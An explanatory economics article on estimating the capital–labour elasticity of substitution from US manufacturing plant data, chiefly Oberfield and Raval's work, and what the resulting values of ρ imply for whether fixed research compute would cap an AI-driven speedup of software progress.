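# Using manufacturing data to estimate how far researchers can replace compute in AI research (the parameter ρ)

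## What ρ measures and why it matters for AI research

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another, such as workers with machines. John Hicks introduced the idea in 1932, and economists write it as σ (sigma). Many also use ρ (rho), which expresses the same information in a form that can be used directly in a formula for output. The best-known estimates are for capital and labour in manufacturing. Since 2025, people who forecast AI development have applied those estimates to AI research, where the two inputs are thinking and computing power.

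AI companies improve their software partly by thinking (having ideas, writing code, interpreting results) and partly by running experiments on chips. If AI systems supplied an enormous amount of this thinking while the stock of chips stayed the same, how much faster would the software improve?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so this would be very roughly a thousandfold rise in cognitive labour, the thinking work that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. The enlarged workforce would build better AI systems, which would enlarge it again. If this loop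 made progress accelerate with no added hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

The obvious obstacle is research compute, the computing power that runs experiments. Extra thinking keeps producing progress if clever design can replace experiments, but a fixed stock of chips limits progress if every idea needs its own compute-heavy test. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. ρ measures how far researchers can replace compute.

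### One formula with two sets of labels

The usual tool is the CES production function, a formula that turns two inputs into output (the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In a factory, Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. The share parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, credits Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow with introducing the formula in a 1961 paper. It had appeared earlier, though. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, mentions that Solow and Trevor Swan each used it in 1956, and that it has been attributed to a 1954 paper by Dickinson.

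The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted mean, and then undoes the power. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted mean, so a fixed number of workers can always replace a machine. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, output comes to depend only on the scarcer input, just as a second driver adds nothing if there is only one truck. Between these extremes, as ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α × L^(1 − α).

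*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research non-profit Forethought, uses the same equation with K as research compute, L as cognitive labour and Y as the pace of software progress. Setting K and L to 1 at today's levels makes Y equal to 1 today, so Y = 3 means progress at three times the present speed.

AI research may not follow this formula. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think the true function is not obvious, because it depends on how much extra intelligence contributes to research and how AI systems differ from people, and researchers understand neither well.

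### From prices to σ

Nobody can observe ρ directly. Most estimates rest on what firms do when prices change, and the reasoning takes only a few lines.

Take a firm that wants to produce a given quantity as cheaply as possible. It pays a wage w for each unit of labour and a price r for each unit of capital, such as an hour's machine rental. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar the firm spends on machines adds exactly as much output as the last dollar it spends on workers; otherwise it could move a dollar across and save money. For the CES function that condition is

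(α/(1 − α)) × (K/L)^(ρ − 1) = r/w

Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

and the constant is σ ln(α/(1 − α)). So σ is the percentage by which the firm raises its ratio of capital to labour when the wage rises by one per cent relative to the price of capital. In the CES function it is the same at every ratio, which is where the name comes from.

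Say a plant uses 100 machine-hours for every 100 hours of work, and an hour of either costs $20. The wage then doubles to $40 while machine rental stays at $20. The owners re-equip and eventually use 162 machine-hours for every 100 hours of work. The natural logarithm of 1.62 is 0.48 and that of 2 is 0.69, so σ is 0.48/0.69, or about 0.7.

Per 100 hours of work, the plant now spends $4,000 on wages and $3,240 on machines, so labour's share of cost has risen from 50 to 55 per cent even though the owners moved towards machines. This happens whenever σ is below one, and economists then call the inputs complements. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and the owners would move so far towards machines that labour's share would fall. If σ is exactly one, the Cobb–Douglas case, they would use 200 machine-hours and the shares would stay at half each.

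The last column below applies the same doubling of the relative wage to other values of σ.

| σ | ρ = (σ − 1)/σ | Inputs are | K/L multiplies by, when w/r doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | complements | 1.23 |
| 0.45 | −1.22 | complements | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | −1 | complements | 1.41 |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | complements | 1.53 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | complements | 1.62 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | complements | 1.83 |
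| 1 | 0 | Cobb–Douglas | 2.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | substitutes | 2.38 |

Comparing ρ across papers requires checking its sign convention first, because some economists put −ρ in the exponents. This makes σ equal to 1/(1 + ρ) and gives complements a positive ρ. *Economic Crises in a Model with Capital Scarcity and Self-Reflexive Confidence* (2021) uses this convention.

The equation can be applied to AI companies fairly easily. The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, with research compute as K, human researchers as L, their pay as w and the rental price of AI chips as r. A company also has to decide how much to spend on training models and serving customers. Whitfill and Wu set those decisions aside by splitting the problem into two steps. The company first decides how much research effort it wants, then buys that effort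 as cheaply as it can, and only the second step involves σ.

This assumes that firms minimise cost and that the constant does not change. If machines improved in the same years that wages rose, the plant might have bought more of them anyway, and 0.7 would be wrong.

### The ceiling

Now fix research compute at K = 1 and let cognitive labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows: at ρ = −0.4 it is 0.06 for a thousandfold increase and 0.004 for a millionfold one. In the limit the labour term vanishes and what remains is

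Y = α^(1/ρ)

The ceiling is the highest multiple of today's pace that unlimited cognitive labour could reach on a fixed stock of chips. With α = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, about 5.7 at −0.4, 32 at −0.2 and 1,024 at −0.1. If ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling.

Halving ρ squares the ceiling, so small disagreements about σ lead to large disagreements about AI. The manufacturing estimate that entered the AI debate, σ = 0.7, gives a ρ of −0.43 and a ceiling of 5.0. Forethought rounds ρ to −0.4, which raises the ceiling to about 6. At a σ of 0.95, compute and labour are still technically complements, but the ceiling is above 500,000, which is too high to matter in practice.

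To see how soon the ceiling begins to matter, we can compare ρ = −0.4 with Cobb–Douglas when labour increases tenfold and compute stays fixed. At ρ = −0.4, ten to the power ρ is 0.398, its average with 1 is 0.699, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives a 2.4-fold increase in output. Under Cobb–Douglas, output increases by the square root of ten, or 3.2-fold. The next table repeats the calculation for larger increases in labour, with α still at 0.5.

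| Cognitive labour (today = 1) | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the values in the four columns on the right would be hard to tell apart in practice. At a thousandfold, roughly the increase that Chan and colleagues' estimate implies, they range from about 5 to 32. By then, if ρ is −0.4, another one per cent of labour speeds up progress by only 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent at the start.

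Chan and colleagues argue for large speedups on the grounds that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. They may well be right about the slowdown, but it does little to settle ρ. With a tenth of the labour, the formula gives 32 per cent of today's pace under Cobb–Douglas and 24 per cent at ρ = −0.4. The slowdown is worse when labour and compute are complements, which is also when adding researchers helps least.

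The share parameter, α, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Forethought treats it as the less important of the two parameters and assumes 0.5. When K and L both start at 1, the cost condition above makes α equal to compute's share of research spending, so spending data offer a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest counts as compute, α is about 0.67 and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 drops from 5.7 to 2.8. For research and development in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses US National Science Foundation data that put labour's share of spending at around 70 per cent. The corresponding α of 0.3 would raise the same ceiling to 20. Neither figure cleanly measures the split between research compute and cognitive labour in an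 AI laboratory, but moving from one to the other changes the ceiling about as much as a sizeable change in ρ would.

### Which compute, and what kind of limit

Forethought's version treats Y as the pace of progress itself. Whitfill and Wu add a step that makes the connection to an intelligence explosion clearer. In their model, the CES function produces research effort, F, and software quality, A, improves at the rate

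dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ is at most one and accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, while φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, so cognitive labour grows with A.

If σ is below one, F has a ceiling, and growth becomes explosive only if φ is above one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above one, the condition loosens to φ + λ > 1, which they think is possible given the existing evidence. Cobb–Douglas falls between the two, with the condition φ + (1 − α)λ > 1. These conditions describe the very long run. A ceiling of 32 rules out endless acceleration, but one year could still bring as much progress as decades at today's pace, at least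 until ideas become harder to find.

The definition of K matters as much as the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish compute for experiments, compute for training, and inference compute, which runs finished models, including any that do AI research. The bottleneck argument is about compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also uses a CES function for AI research, with σ = 0.61, but K in his model is inference compute. He warns that the model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments.

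His function also has a ceiling, set by the tasks that only people can do. With half of all tasks automated, unlimited AI labour would raise research to 5.9 times what the human staff could do alone, and this ceiling rises as AI systems learn more tasks. Putting the same σ into the formula for fixed research compute, with α at 0.5, gives a ceiling of 3.0, which automation cannot raise because it reflects the difficulty of replacing experiments rather than people.

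For most of the formula's history, the value of σ made little difference to forecasts of growth. Nerlove reports a calculation by Richard Nelson for 1947 to 1960, when the capital stock grew about 3 per cent a year faster than the labour force. With labour's share of output at two-thirds, assuming a σ of 0.5 instead of 1 changes predicted growth by about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nelson concluded that economists gain little by using the CES function over short periods when capital and labour grow at similar rates. Nerlove replied that σ could matter much more over long periods or when one input grows far faster than the other. A thousandfold rise in cognitive labour with a fixed stock of chips is an extreme case of the latter. If σ barely affects output in ordinary times, output figures from those times also contain very little information about σ. Many of the early studies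 in Nerlove's survey relied on wage differences instead.

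## The study of US manufacturing plants behind the figure of 0.7

Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow (1961), in *Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency*, used wage differences between countries. An hour of work in a textile mill cost far more in the United States than in a poor country. If mills everywhere could choose from the same techniques, mills in rich countries would use less labour for each unit of cloth, and the size of the difference would show how easily capital replaces labour.

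The four economists collected figures for 24 manufacturing industries in up to 19 countries. Reliable figures on capital were scarce, but the CES function let them manage without any. A firm in a competitive market hires until the last hour of work adds just enough output to cover the wage. If doubling both inputs doubles output, the CES function turns that condition into

ln(Y/L) = constant + σ ln w

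For each industry, σ is the slope of a line relating the logarithm of output per worker to the logarithm of the wage across countries. The slopes ranged from about 0.72 to 1.01 (ρ from about −0.39 to 0.01), and nearly all were below one. Biddle describes the paper's impact on economic research as immediate and substantial.

The method needs competitive markets and workers of similar skill in every country. It also needs each industry to have the same production function everywhere, so that a rich country's factories differ from a poor country's only because they face different wages. That is hard to believe. Suppose that factories in some countries get more output from the same machines and workers, and that this efficiency rises by b per cent for every one per cent rise in the wage. The measured slope is then

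σ + (1 − σ)b

If the true σ is 0.5 and b is 0.6, the slope is 0.8. Rich countries probably had more efficient factories, so such estimates are probably too close to one.

### Comparing plants inside one country

The figure of 0.7 comes from a working paper that Ezra Oberfield of Princeton University and Devesh Raval of the US Federal Trade Commission released in 2014. They estimated the elasticity for US manufacturing as a whole at about 0.7 and found it stable since 1970. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), the journal version, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

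The study estimated σ to explain why labour's share of income in US manufacturing fell from about 73 per cent in 1970 to 55 per cent in 2011. If σ is below one, rising wages should have pushed labour's share up, so something else must have pulled it down by more. By the study's estimate, automation, offshoring and other changes in the demand for labour relative to capital lowered labour's share by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010. If σ were 2, the same calculation would give only 7 points.

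Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that national data on output, inputs and marginal products over time are not enough to identify σ, because changes in technology can produce the same pattern as changes in prices. Oberfield and Raval therefore compared plants in a single year, when the technology available nationwide was the same for all of them.

Most of the plant-level work appears in Raval (2018; journal version 2019), *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*. The US Census Bureau collects data on all the country's manufacturing plants every five years. Raval used the five censuses from 1987 to 2007, each with about 184,000 to 209,000 usable plants. He left out very small plants, typically those with fewer than five employees, because the Bureau has no capital or output data for them. The *Supplement to “Micro Data and Macro Technology”* (Oberfield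 and Raval, 2021) also drops plants that opened in the census year.

Labour cost is the plant's total wages and salaries. Capital cost is harder to measure because most firms own their machines and buildings, so no rental payment appears in their accounts. Raval multiplied the Bureau's estimate of each plant's capital stock by an annual rental rate. That rate is based on the assumption that investors require a fixed real return, which Oberfield and Raval put at 3.5 per cent.

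These figures already cast doubt on Cobb–Douglas. Under Cobb–Douglas, every plant in an industry would spend the same fraction of its capital and labour costs on capital (its capital share). Among producers of ready-mixed concrete in 1987, the most common capital share was slightly above 20 per cent, but many plants were below 10 per cent or above 30 per cent. In the median industry, the plant at the 90th percentile had a capital share 3.6 times that of the plant at the 10th. Some of this variation is surely measurement error. But plants with an unusually high ratio of capital costs to labour costs tended to still have a high ratio ten years later, which random error would not produce.

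### The wage regression

To estimate σ, Raval needed plants that faced different wages. He divided the 48 contiguous states into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. For each zone he calculated an average wage, adjusted for workers' education, experience, occupation and other characteristics. The zones' wages in 1990 and 2000 had a correlation of 0.93, so zones with relatively high wages in 1990 mostly still had them in 2000. The estimates should therefore reflect long-run choices about equipment, which matter more here than temporary responses to a tight labour market.

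The cost-minimisation equation from the previous section relates K/L to input prices. Subtracting ln(w/r) from both sides turns it into an equation about spending:

ln(rK/wL) = constant + (σ − 1) ln w

The price of capital, r, is part of the constant because Raval assumes that machines cost the same everywhere in the country. The regression also controls for each plant's detailed industry, its age and whether its owner has other plants.

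Measuring labour by spending counts highly skilled workers as more labour, because a plant that employs them has a larger wage bill. The local wage comes from a separate survey of workers, so an error in one plant's wage records does not appear on both sides of the equation.

Readers can check the result against Raval's plot for 1987, in which the ratio of capital costs to labour costs falls by about 20 per cent as the local wage rises by about 50 per cent. The natural logarithms of 0.8 and 1.5 are −0.22 and 0.41, so the slope is about −0.55, and σ, which is one plus the slope, is about 0.45. Plants in high-wage areas use about 20 per cent more capital for each unit of labour, but they would have to use 50 per cent more to keep the two shares of cost the same.

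The next table gives Raval's estimates for all manufacturing plants together. The instruments column uses wages that aren't adjusted for skill, and the last column compares plants owned by the same company.

| Census | Wages adjusted for skill | Wages not adjusted | All instruments | Plants of the same company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 1992 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
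| 1997 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 2002 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 2007 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Raval's usual summary, a plant-level σ of 0.3 to 0.5, comes from the first column of estimates. The second column averages about 0.13 higher, mainly because it uses wages that aren't adjusted for skill. Those wages are higher in some places partly because workers there are more skilled, which doesn't make labour of a given skill level more expensive. Raval also estimated σ separately for 19 broad industries in 1987. All the estimates were below one, and 18 were between 0.15 and 0.75. He could statistically reject a value of one in 17 of the industries.

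### Separating wages from productivity

Comparing commuting zones could create the same problem as comparing countries. Workers in high-wage zones may get more done for reasons unrelated to their plant's choice of machines. The estimate would then be σ + (1 − σ)b, as before, where b is now the percentage by which labour productivity rises for each one per cent rise in the local wage. If b were 0.3 and the true σ were 0.2, the estimate would be 0.44.

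Economists deal with this by using an instrument, something that changes the local wage but has no other connection with how plants combine capital and labour. One set of Raval's instruments consists of measures of climate and terrain, such as sunshine, humidity and slope, which affect wages because workers accept lower pay in pleasant places. He excluded distance from the coast because it also affects trade, and so might affect a plant's productivity directly.

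Another instrument, named after the economist Timothy Bartik, uses each zone's mix of industries. If hospitals are expanding nationally, factories in a zone with many hospital jobs will probably face more competition for workers and have to pay more. Raval left manufacturing industries out of this calculation so that a boom in a plant's own industry could not affect the result. Two related instruments, from Beaudry, Green and Sand, also account for which industries pay well, because a factory worker with a good chance of a well-paid job elsewhere can bargain for higher wages.

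The estimates average 0.48 with all the instruments together, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary regressions on the same wage data. The difference is in the direction we would expect from the productivity problem, but it is small. Each instrument on its own gives a value between about 0.3 and 0.6.

These results are reassuring only if the instruments are valid, and there is some evidence that they are not. In formal tests, Raval rejected the validity of the climate and terrain measures in all five censuses, of the Bartik instrument in two, and of the Beaudry, Green and Sand pair also in two. After further checks, he concluded that the departures from validity were small and came mostly from a few of the climate and terrain measures. His conclusion is supported by the similar answers that very different instruments give, though the instruments could share a flaw.

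Karabarbounis, in discussion slides also called *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, considered the Bartik instrument unconvincing. A zone's initial mix of industries may result from the same long-lasting differences in labour productivity that the instrument is supposed to remove. If he is right, the true σ is probably lower than the estimates, since productive zones tend to pay more.

His other objection was that the regression leaves out the price of capital, which may vary with local wages and could bias the estimate in either direction. Building costs are higher where construction workers earn more, which would push the estimate towards one. If companies in high-wage cities can borrow more cheaply, the estimate would be too low. A true σ of 0.53 would be estimated as 0.44 if the cost of capital fell by 0.2 per cent for each one per cent rise in the wage.

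Raval tested the point about buildings by repeating the regression with equipment alone, since manufacturers sell equipment nationally. His estimates of 0.45 for 1987 and 0.47 for 1992 were almost identical to the originals. Borrowing costs are harder to rule out. To allow for them, he compared plants owned by the same company, which presumably borrow on similar terms, and σ rose to between 0.55 and 0.66. He suggests that this could mean capital is cheaper in high-wage areas. It could also mean that large companies pay similar wages at all their plants, in which case local averages exaggerate the wage differences their managers face and push the estimate towards one. Oberfield and Raval find smaller wage gaps within companies than between plants in general, which supports the second explanation, but it seems premature to dismiss the higher estimates altogether.

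Errors in measuring capital matter less. Using the book value of capital lowers the average estimate by about 0.05, and using only plants with longer investment records raises it by about 0.08. Together, these checks make it hard to argue for a plant-level σ near one.

### From one plant to the whole sector

A sector can replace labour with capital even if none of its plants can. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy of plants with fixed proportions of capital and labour can behave, as a whole, as if it had a Cobb–Douglas production function.

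For example, two plants of equal size might make competing products. One spends 80 per cent of its capital and labour costs on capital, the other spends 20 per cent, and neither can change its mix. If wages rise, the plant that relies on labour has to raise its price more, and some customers switch to the other plant. The industry then uses more capital per worker, even though neither plant has changed its mix.

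Oberfield and Raval turn this into a formula. In the simplest version, where plants use only capital and labour, the elasticity for the whole industry is

σ(industry) = (1 − χ)σ + χε

Here σ is the elasticity inside plants and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when it raises its price by one per cent while its competitors do not. The weight χ (chi) measures how much the plants differ:

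χ = Σ θᵢ(αᵢ − α)² / (α(1 − α))

Here αᵢ is capital's share of cost at plant i, α is capital's share across the industry, and θᵢ is plant i's share of the industry's spending on capital and labour. If every plant has the same capital share, χ is zero and only changes inside plants matter. If some plants use only capital and the rest only labour, χ is one and only customers' choices matter.

The formula holds because capital's share in the industry is an average of the plants' shares, weighted by each plant's spending. A wage rise changes this average in two ways. It changes each plant's capital share, by an amount that depends on σ, and it shifts spending towards plants that use more capital, by an amount that depends on ε.

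For the pair of plants above, α is 0.5 and χ is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. With σ at zero and ε at 3, the industry's elasticity is 0.36 × 3, or 1.08. Someone who saw only industry totals would conclude that capital and labour were substitutes, even though neither plant can replace one with the other.

Real plants differ much less than this. In 1987 χ averaged about 0.1 across US manufacturing industries and was below 0.2 in all of them. χ can be this low even when capital shares vary widely, as they do in Raval's data, because it depends on the square of the differences. If capital's average share is 0.3, a χ of 0.1 implies that the share has a standard deviation of about 0.14 across plants.

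### Working through the 1987 figures

The full calculation has to allow for purchased materials. A wage rise at the plant does not directly change the cost of these materials, so the plant's price rises by less and it loses fewer customers. The plant can also buy parts that it used to make. Oberfield and Raval therefore replace ε with a weighted average of ε and ζ (zeta), the elasticity of substitution between materials and the plant's own capital and labour. The weight on ζ is approximately the share of materials in total cost, which averaged 0.52.

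They estimate ζ from local wages, as they do σ, and get 1.03 for 1987. For ε they have no direct evidence of how customers react to prices, so they infer it from profit margins. A firm whose customers leave easily cannot charge much above cost, and under their model the most profitable price is ε/(ε − 1) times cost. If revenue is 25 per cent above cost, ε must be 5, which was the average for 1987. The combined figure is

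0.48 × 5.0 + 0.52 × 1.03 = 2.9

With σ at 0.43, their average of the separate industry estimates for 1987, the elasticity for a typical industry is

0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68

which matches the figure they report. Moving from industries to the whole sector repeats the procedure, because a wage rise also shifts spending from industries that use a lot of labour to those that use less. Industries differ less than plants do, with a χ of 0.07, and customers do not switch between them as readily. A car is a poor replacement for a loaf of bread. The demand elasticity here is about 1.

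The table below splits the result by what changes when wages rise. It uses rounded averages, so it comes to 0.70 rather than the 0.72 that Oberfield and Raval obtain from the full data.

| What changes when wages rise | Calculation | Contribution to σ |
|---|---|---|
| Plants use more capital per worker | 0.93 × 0.9 × 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Customers switch to plants that use more capital | 0.93 × 0.1 × 0.48 × 5.0 | 0.22 |
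| Plants change how much material they buy in | 0.93 × 0.1 × 0.52 × 1.03 | 0.05 |
| Spending moves between industries | 0.07 × 1 | 0.07 |
| Whole sector | | 0.70 |

Only the top row describes how far machines can replace workers in making a particular product. The second and fourth rows, which together contribute 0.29, come almost entirely from customers changing what they buy. The third reflects plants' decisions about what to make on site and what to buy from suppliers. Oberfield and Raval attribute 58 per cent of the sector's elasticity in 1987 to changes inside plants. The rounded averages here give about half, and the difference may come from the method of averaging across industries.

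For a single process, the relevant figure is the full 0.43. The formula reduces it to 0.36 only because it gives some weight to reallocation between plants. If the plants were identical, χ would be zero and there would be no reduction. The difference between substitution within a process and reallocation matters for AI research because a laboratory has no customers choosing between its experiments, although its managers can move effort between projects that need more or less compute.

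Oberfield and Raval also checked their aggregation against local data. They added up the data for the plants in each narrowly defined industry and location, then estimated σ from those totals. The results were fairly close to those built from individual plants. The estimates were much less consistent for broader industries, probably because the same industry then contains different kinds of plant in different places.

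### From 0.7 to a range

The elasticity of 0.72 is for 1987 only. The same method gives 0.54 for 2007. Holding the elasticities for plants and customers at their 1997 values produces a smaller decline, from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007. The published range comes from these figures, which replace the earlier finding that the elasticity was stable.

About half of the fall in the estimated σ between 1987 and 2007 reflects a drop in the average demand elasticity, ε, from 5.0 to 3.3, not a change in how factories work. Oberfield and Raval inferred this drop from higher profit margins. In their model, an ε of 3.3 means that revenue is about 43 per cent above cost. Margins may have widened because customers became less willing to switch or for some other reason, but the estimated σ would fall either way. Much of the remaining fall comes from the plant-level estimates, which dropped from 0.48 in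 1992 to 0.34 in 1997. Those two estimates use different industry definitions.

Even the range may be slightly too high. It is calculated for a fixed set of plants, but high wages also cause some plants to close and discourage others from opening. Plants on the edge of closing are probably more labour-intensive than average, so their absence affects the measured differences between zones. If part of a plant's cost is fixed overhead, estimating ε from profit margins also gives too high a value. For these reasons Oberfield and Raval treat their baseline, which averages 0.65 across years, as an upper bound.

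For a lower bound, the study followed the same plants over time, comparing each plant's ratio of capital to labour with its ratio five and ten years earlier. The immediate response to a wage change gave a σ of 0.21 (standard error 0.09). Allowing for the slow replacement of equipment raised the long-run estimate to 0.34. With cautious assumptions about customers and materials, that implies a lower bound for the sector averaging 0.35.

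The last column of the next table shows the ceiling that each σ would imply if it also held for research compute and cognitive labour, assuming α = 0.5.

| Estimate | σ | ρ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector, 2014 working paper | 0.7 | −0.43 | 5.0 |
| Sector, published range | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 2.0 to 5.0 |
| Sector, average bounds with plants opening and closing | 0.35 to 0.65 | −1.86 to −0.54 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
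| Plants, comparing zones | 0.3 to 0.5 | −2.33 to −1 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Same plants over time, long run | 0.34 | −1.94 | 1.4 |
| Same plants over time, immediate response | 0.21 | −3.76 | 1.2 |

The figure of 0.7 used in the AI debate is at the top of the published range. Someone who wants the elasticity of a production process would use Raval's plant estimates, which give a ceiling of at most 2 instead of 5.

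It is doubtful that any of these ceilings follows from the data, because a ceiling requires σ to stay constant however much the ratio of the inputs changes. Oberfield and Raval don't claim that it does for the manufacturing sector. They define the sector's elasticity as the response to a small change in wages, and deliberately avoid assuming a production function for manufacturing as a whole. Rising wages shift spending between plants and change the plants' capital shares, which changes χ and therefore the sector's elasticity. *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018) makes the general point that aggregate production functions emerge from the interactions of many different producers. The plant estimates do come from a CES function, and Raval found that the relationship between wages and spending was roughly linear in logarithms, as that function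 predicts, but his plot covers a wage difference of only about 50 per cent.

σ could also be higher over long periods, because expensive labour encourages engineers to invent machines that save labour. If they sell those machines nationwide, plants in cheap and expensive zones can all buy them, and a comparison between zones misses their effect. Oberfield and Raval model this and find that, when the elasticity with existing technology is below one, the elasticity including new inventions lies between that value and one, but they do not estimate where. If it were 0.85, halfway between 0.7 and one, ρ would be −0.18 and the ceiling would be about 51.

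## Why published estimates run from 0.3 to above 1

Oberfield and Raval compared plants in a single year, so they didn't need to measure how technology changed over time. Most other economists have followed countries or industries through time, or compared countries that may use different technology. These other estimates of σ run from about 0.3 to well above one. If they applied to AI research, the low estimates would imply that progress could barely double on a fixed stock of chips, and the high ones that it had no ceiling.

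### How new technology can look like substitution

Suppose wages in a country rise by 2 per cent a year relative to the price of capital, and firms use 3 per cent more capital per worker each year. If the change in relative prices were the only reason firms used more capital per worker, σ would be 3/2, or 1.5.

But machines and workers also become more productive, often at different rates, which economists call biased technical change. The CES function can allow for this if we multiply each input by its productivity, A_K for capital and A_L for labour. The cost-minimisation condition then becomes

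growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (1 − σ) × growth of A_L/A_K

When σ is below one, the last term raises capital per worker whenever labour's productivity grows faster than capital's. If each worker can tend two machines instead of one, a firm needs fewer workers for its machines, even if wages haven't changed.

So the true σ in this country might be only 0.5. Rising wages would then explain 1 of the 3 percentage points, and technology would explain the other 2 if labour's productivity grew 4 per cent a year faster than capital's. The table gives three explanations that fit the same figures exactly.

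| σ | ρ | Growth of K/L due to prices | Growth of K/L due to technology | Required growth of A_L/A_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4% |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 2.5% | 0.5% | −2% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 3.0% | 0 | 0 |

Output data don't help estimate σ, because nobody observes A_K or A_L. If payments to labour and capital add up to the value of output, then for any σ other than one, an economist can find values of A_K and A_L for each year that exactly reproduce output, wages and the price of capital.

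The same problem arises with production functions other than the CES. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez presented an early version of this general result in 1965 and published the proof in 1978, in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*. Stewart and Li quote its central claim in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*: a production function with any elasticity could have produced any given record of one economy's output, inputs and prices, given the right changes in technology. More years of the same kind of data would not solve this. Oberfield and Raval say economists need price changes that are independent of the bias in technology.

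The example is also an extreme case of the problem that can affect comparisons between commuting zones. In it, labour productivity rises by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the wage, so a true σ of 0.5 produces an estimate of 1.5.

Some of the best-known high estimates are open to this objection. Thomas Piketty linked the recent fall in labour's share of income to the growth of capital relative to income. If technical change is neutral, that growth can accompany a falling labour share only when σ is above one, and Piketty's estimates are between 1.3 and 1.6. Oberfield and Raval point out that he did not control for biased technical change. With enough bias, a σ of 0.5 fits the same history.

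### Assumptions that make σ measurable

The theorem applies when economists assume nothing about how technology changes, so one way around it is to add an assumption. The simplest is that capital and labour become more productive at the same rate. The last term of the equation then disappears, and σ is the growth of K/L divided by the growth of w/r. But this method tends to produce a σ near one whatever its true value. Over long periods, the shares of income going to capital and labour have often been fairly stable, which means that K/L and w/r grew at similar rates. If both grow at 2 per cent a year, the method gives a σ of exactly one, but the same data also fit a σ of 0.5 if labour's productivity grows 2 per cent a year faster than capital's.

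Another option is to assume the bias is constant, so that A_L/A_K follows a steady trend. A time trend in the regression can then absorb the effect of technology, and σ is estimated from years when prices depart from their own trend. Many of those departures last only a few years, which is too short for firms to replace much equipment.

Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, challenged the belief that economists cannot estimate σ and the bias of technical change together. In a Monte Carlo analysis, they generated artificial data from production functions with known σ and technical change, then checked which estimation methods recovered those values. Estimating the production function jointly with the conditions for capital and labour worked better than estimating any single equation. It worked especially well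 with a "normalised" production function.

In the plain CES function, the share parameter α depends on the units of measurement, in a way that changes with σ. Two functions with the same α and different values of σ therefore differ in more than how easily one input replaces the other. Normalisation deals with this by measuring output and both inputs relative to a reference point, such as their averages over the period. Every function then passes through that point, whatever its σ, and α is capital's share of income there. Setting K and L to 1 at today's levels does the same for AI research.

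Joint estimation uses three equations, for labour's share, capital's share and output per worker, which must all fit with the same σ and the same productivity paths. As Stewart and Li describe the usual version, each input's productivity grows at the rate

γt^(λ − 1)

where t is time. Growth is constant if λ is 1 and slows down if λ is lower. Two numbers therefore describe each input's productivity over the whole period, where the theorem allows a different value every year. This restriction is what makes σ measurable, so the method doesn't contradict the theorem. It relies on productivity changing smoothly while prices do not. In the example above, A_L/A_K grows steadily under all three explanations, so assuming smooth growth would do little to separate them.

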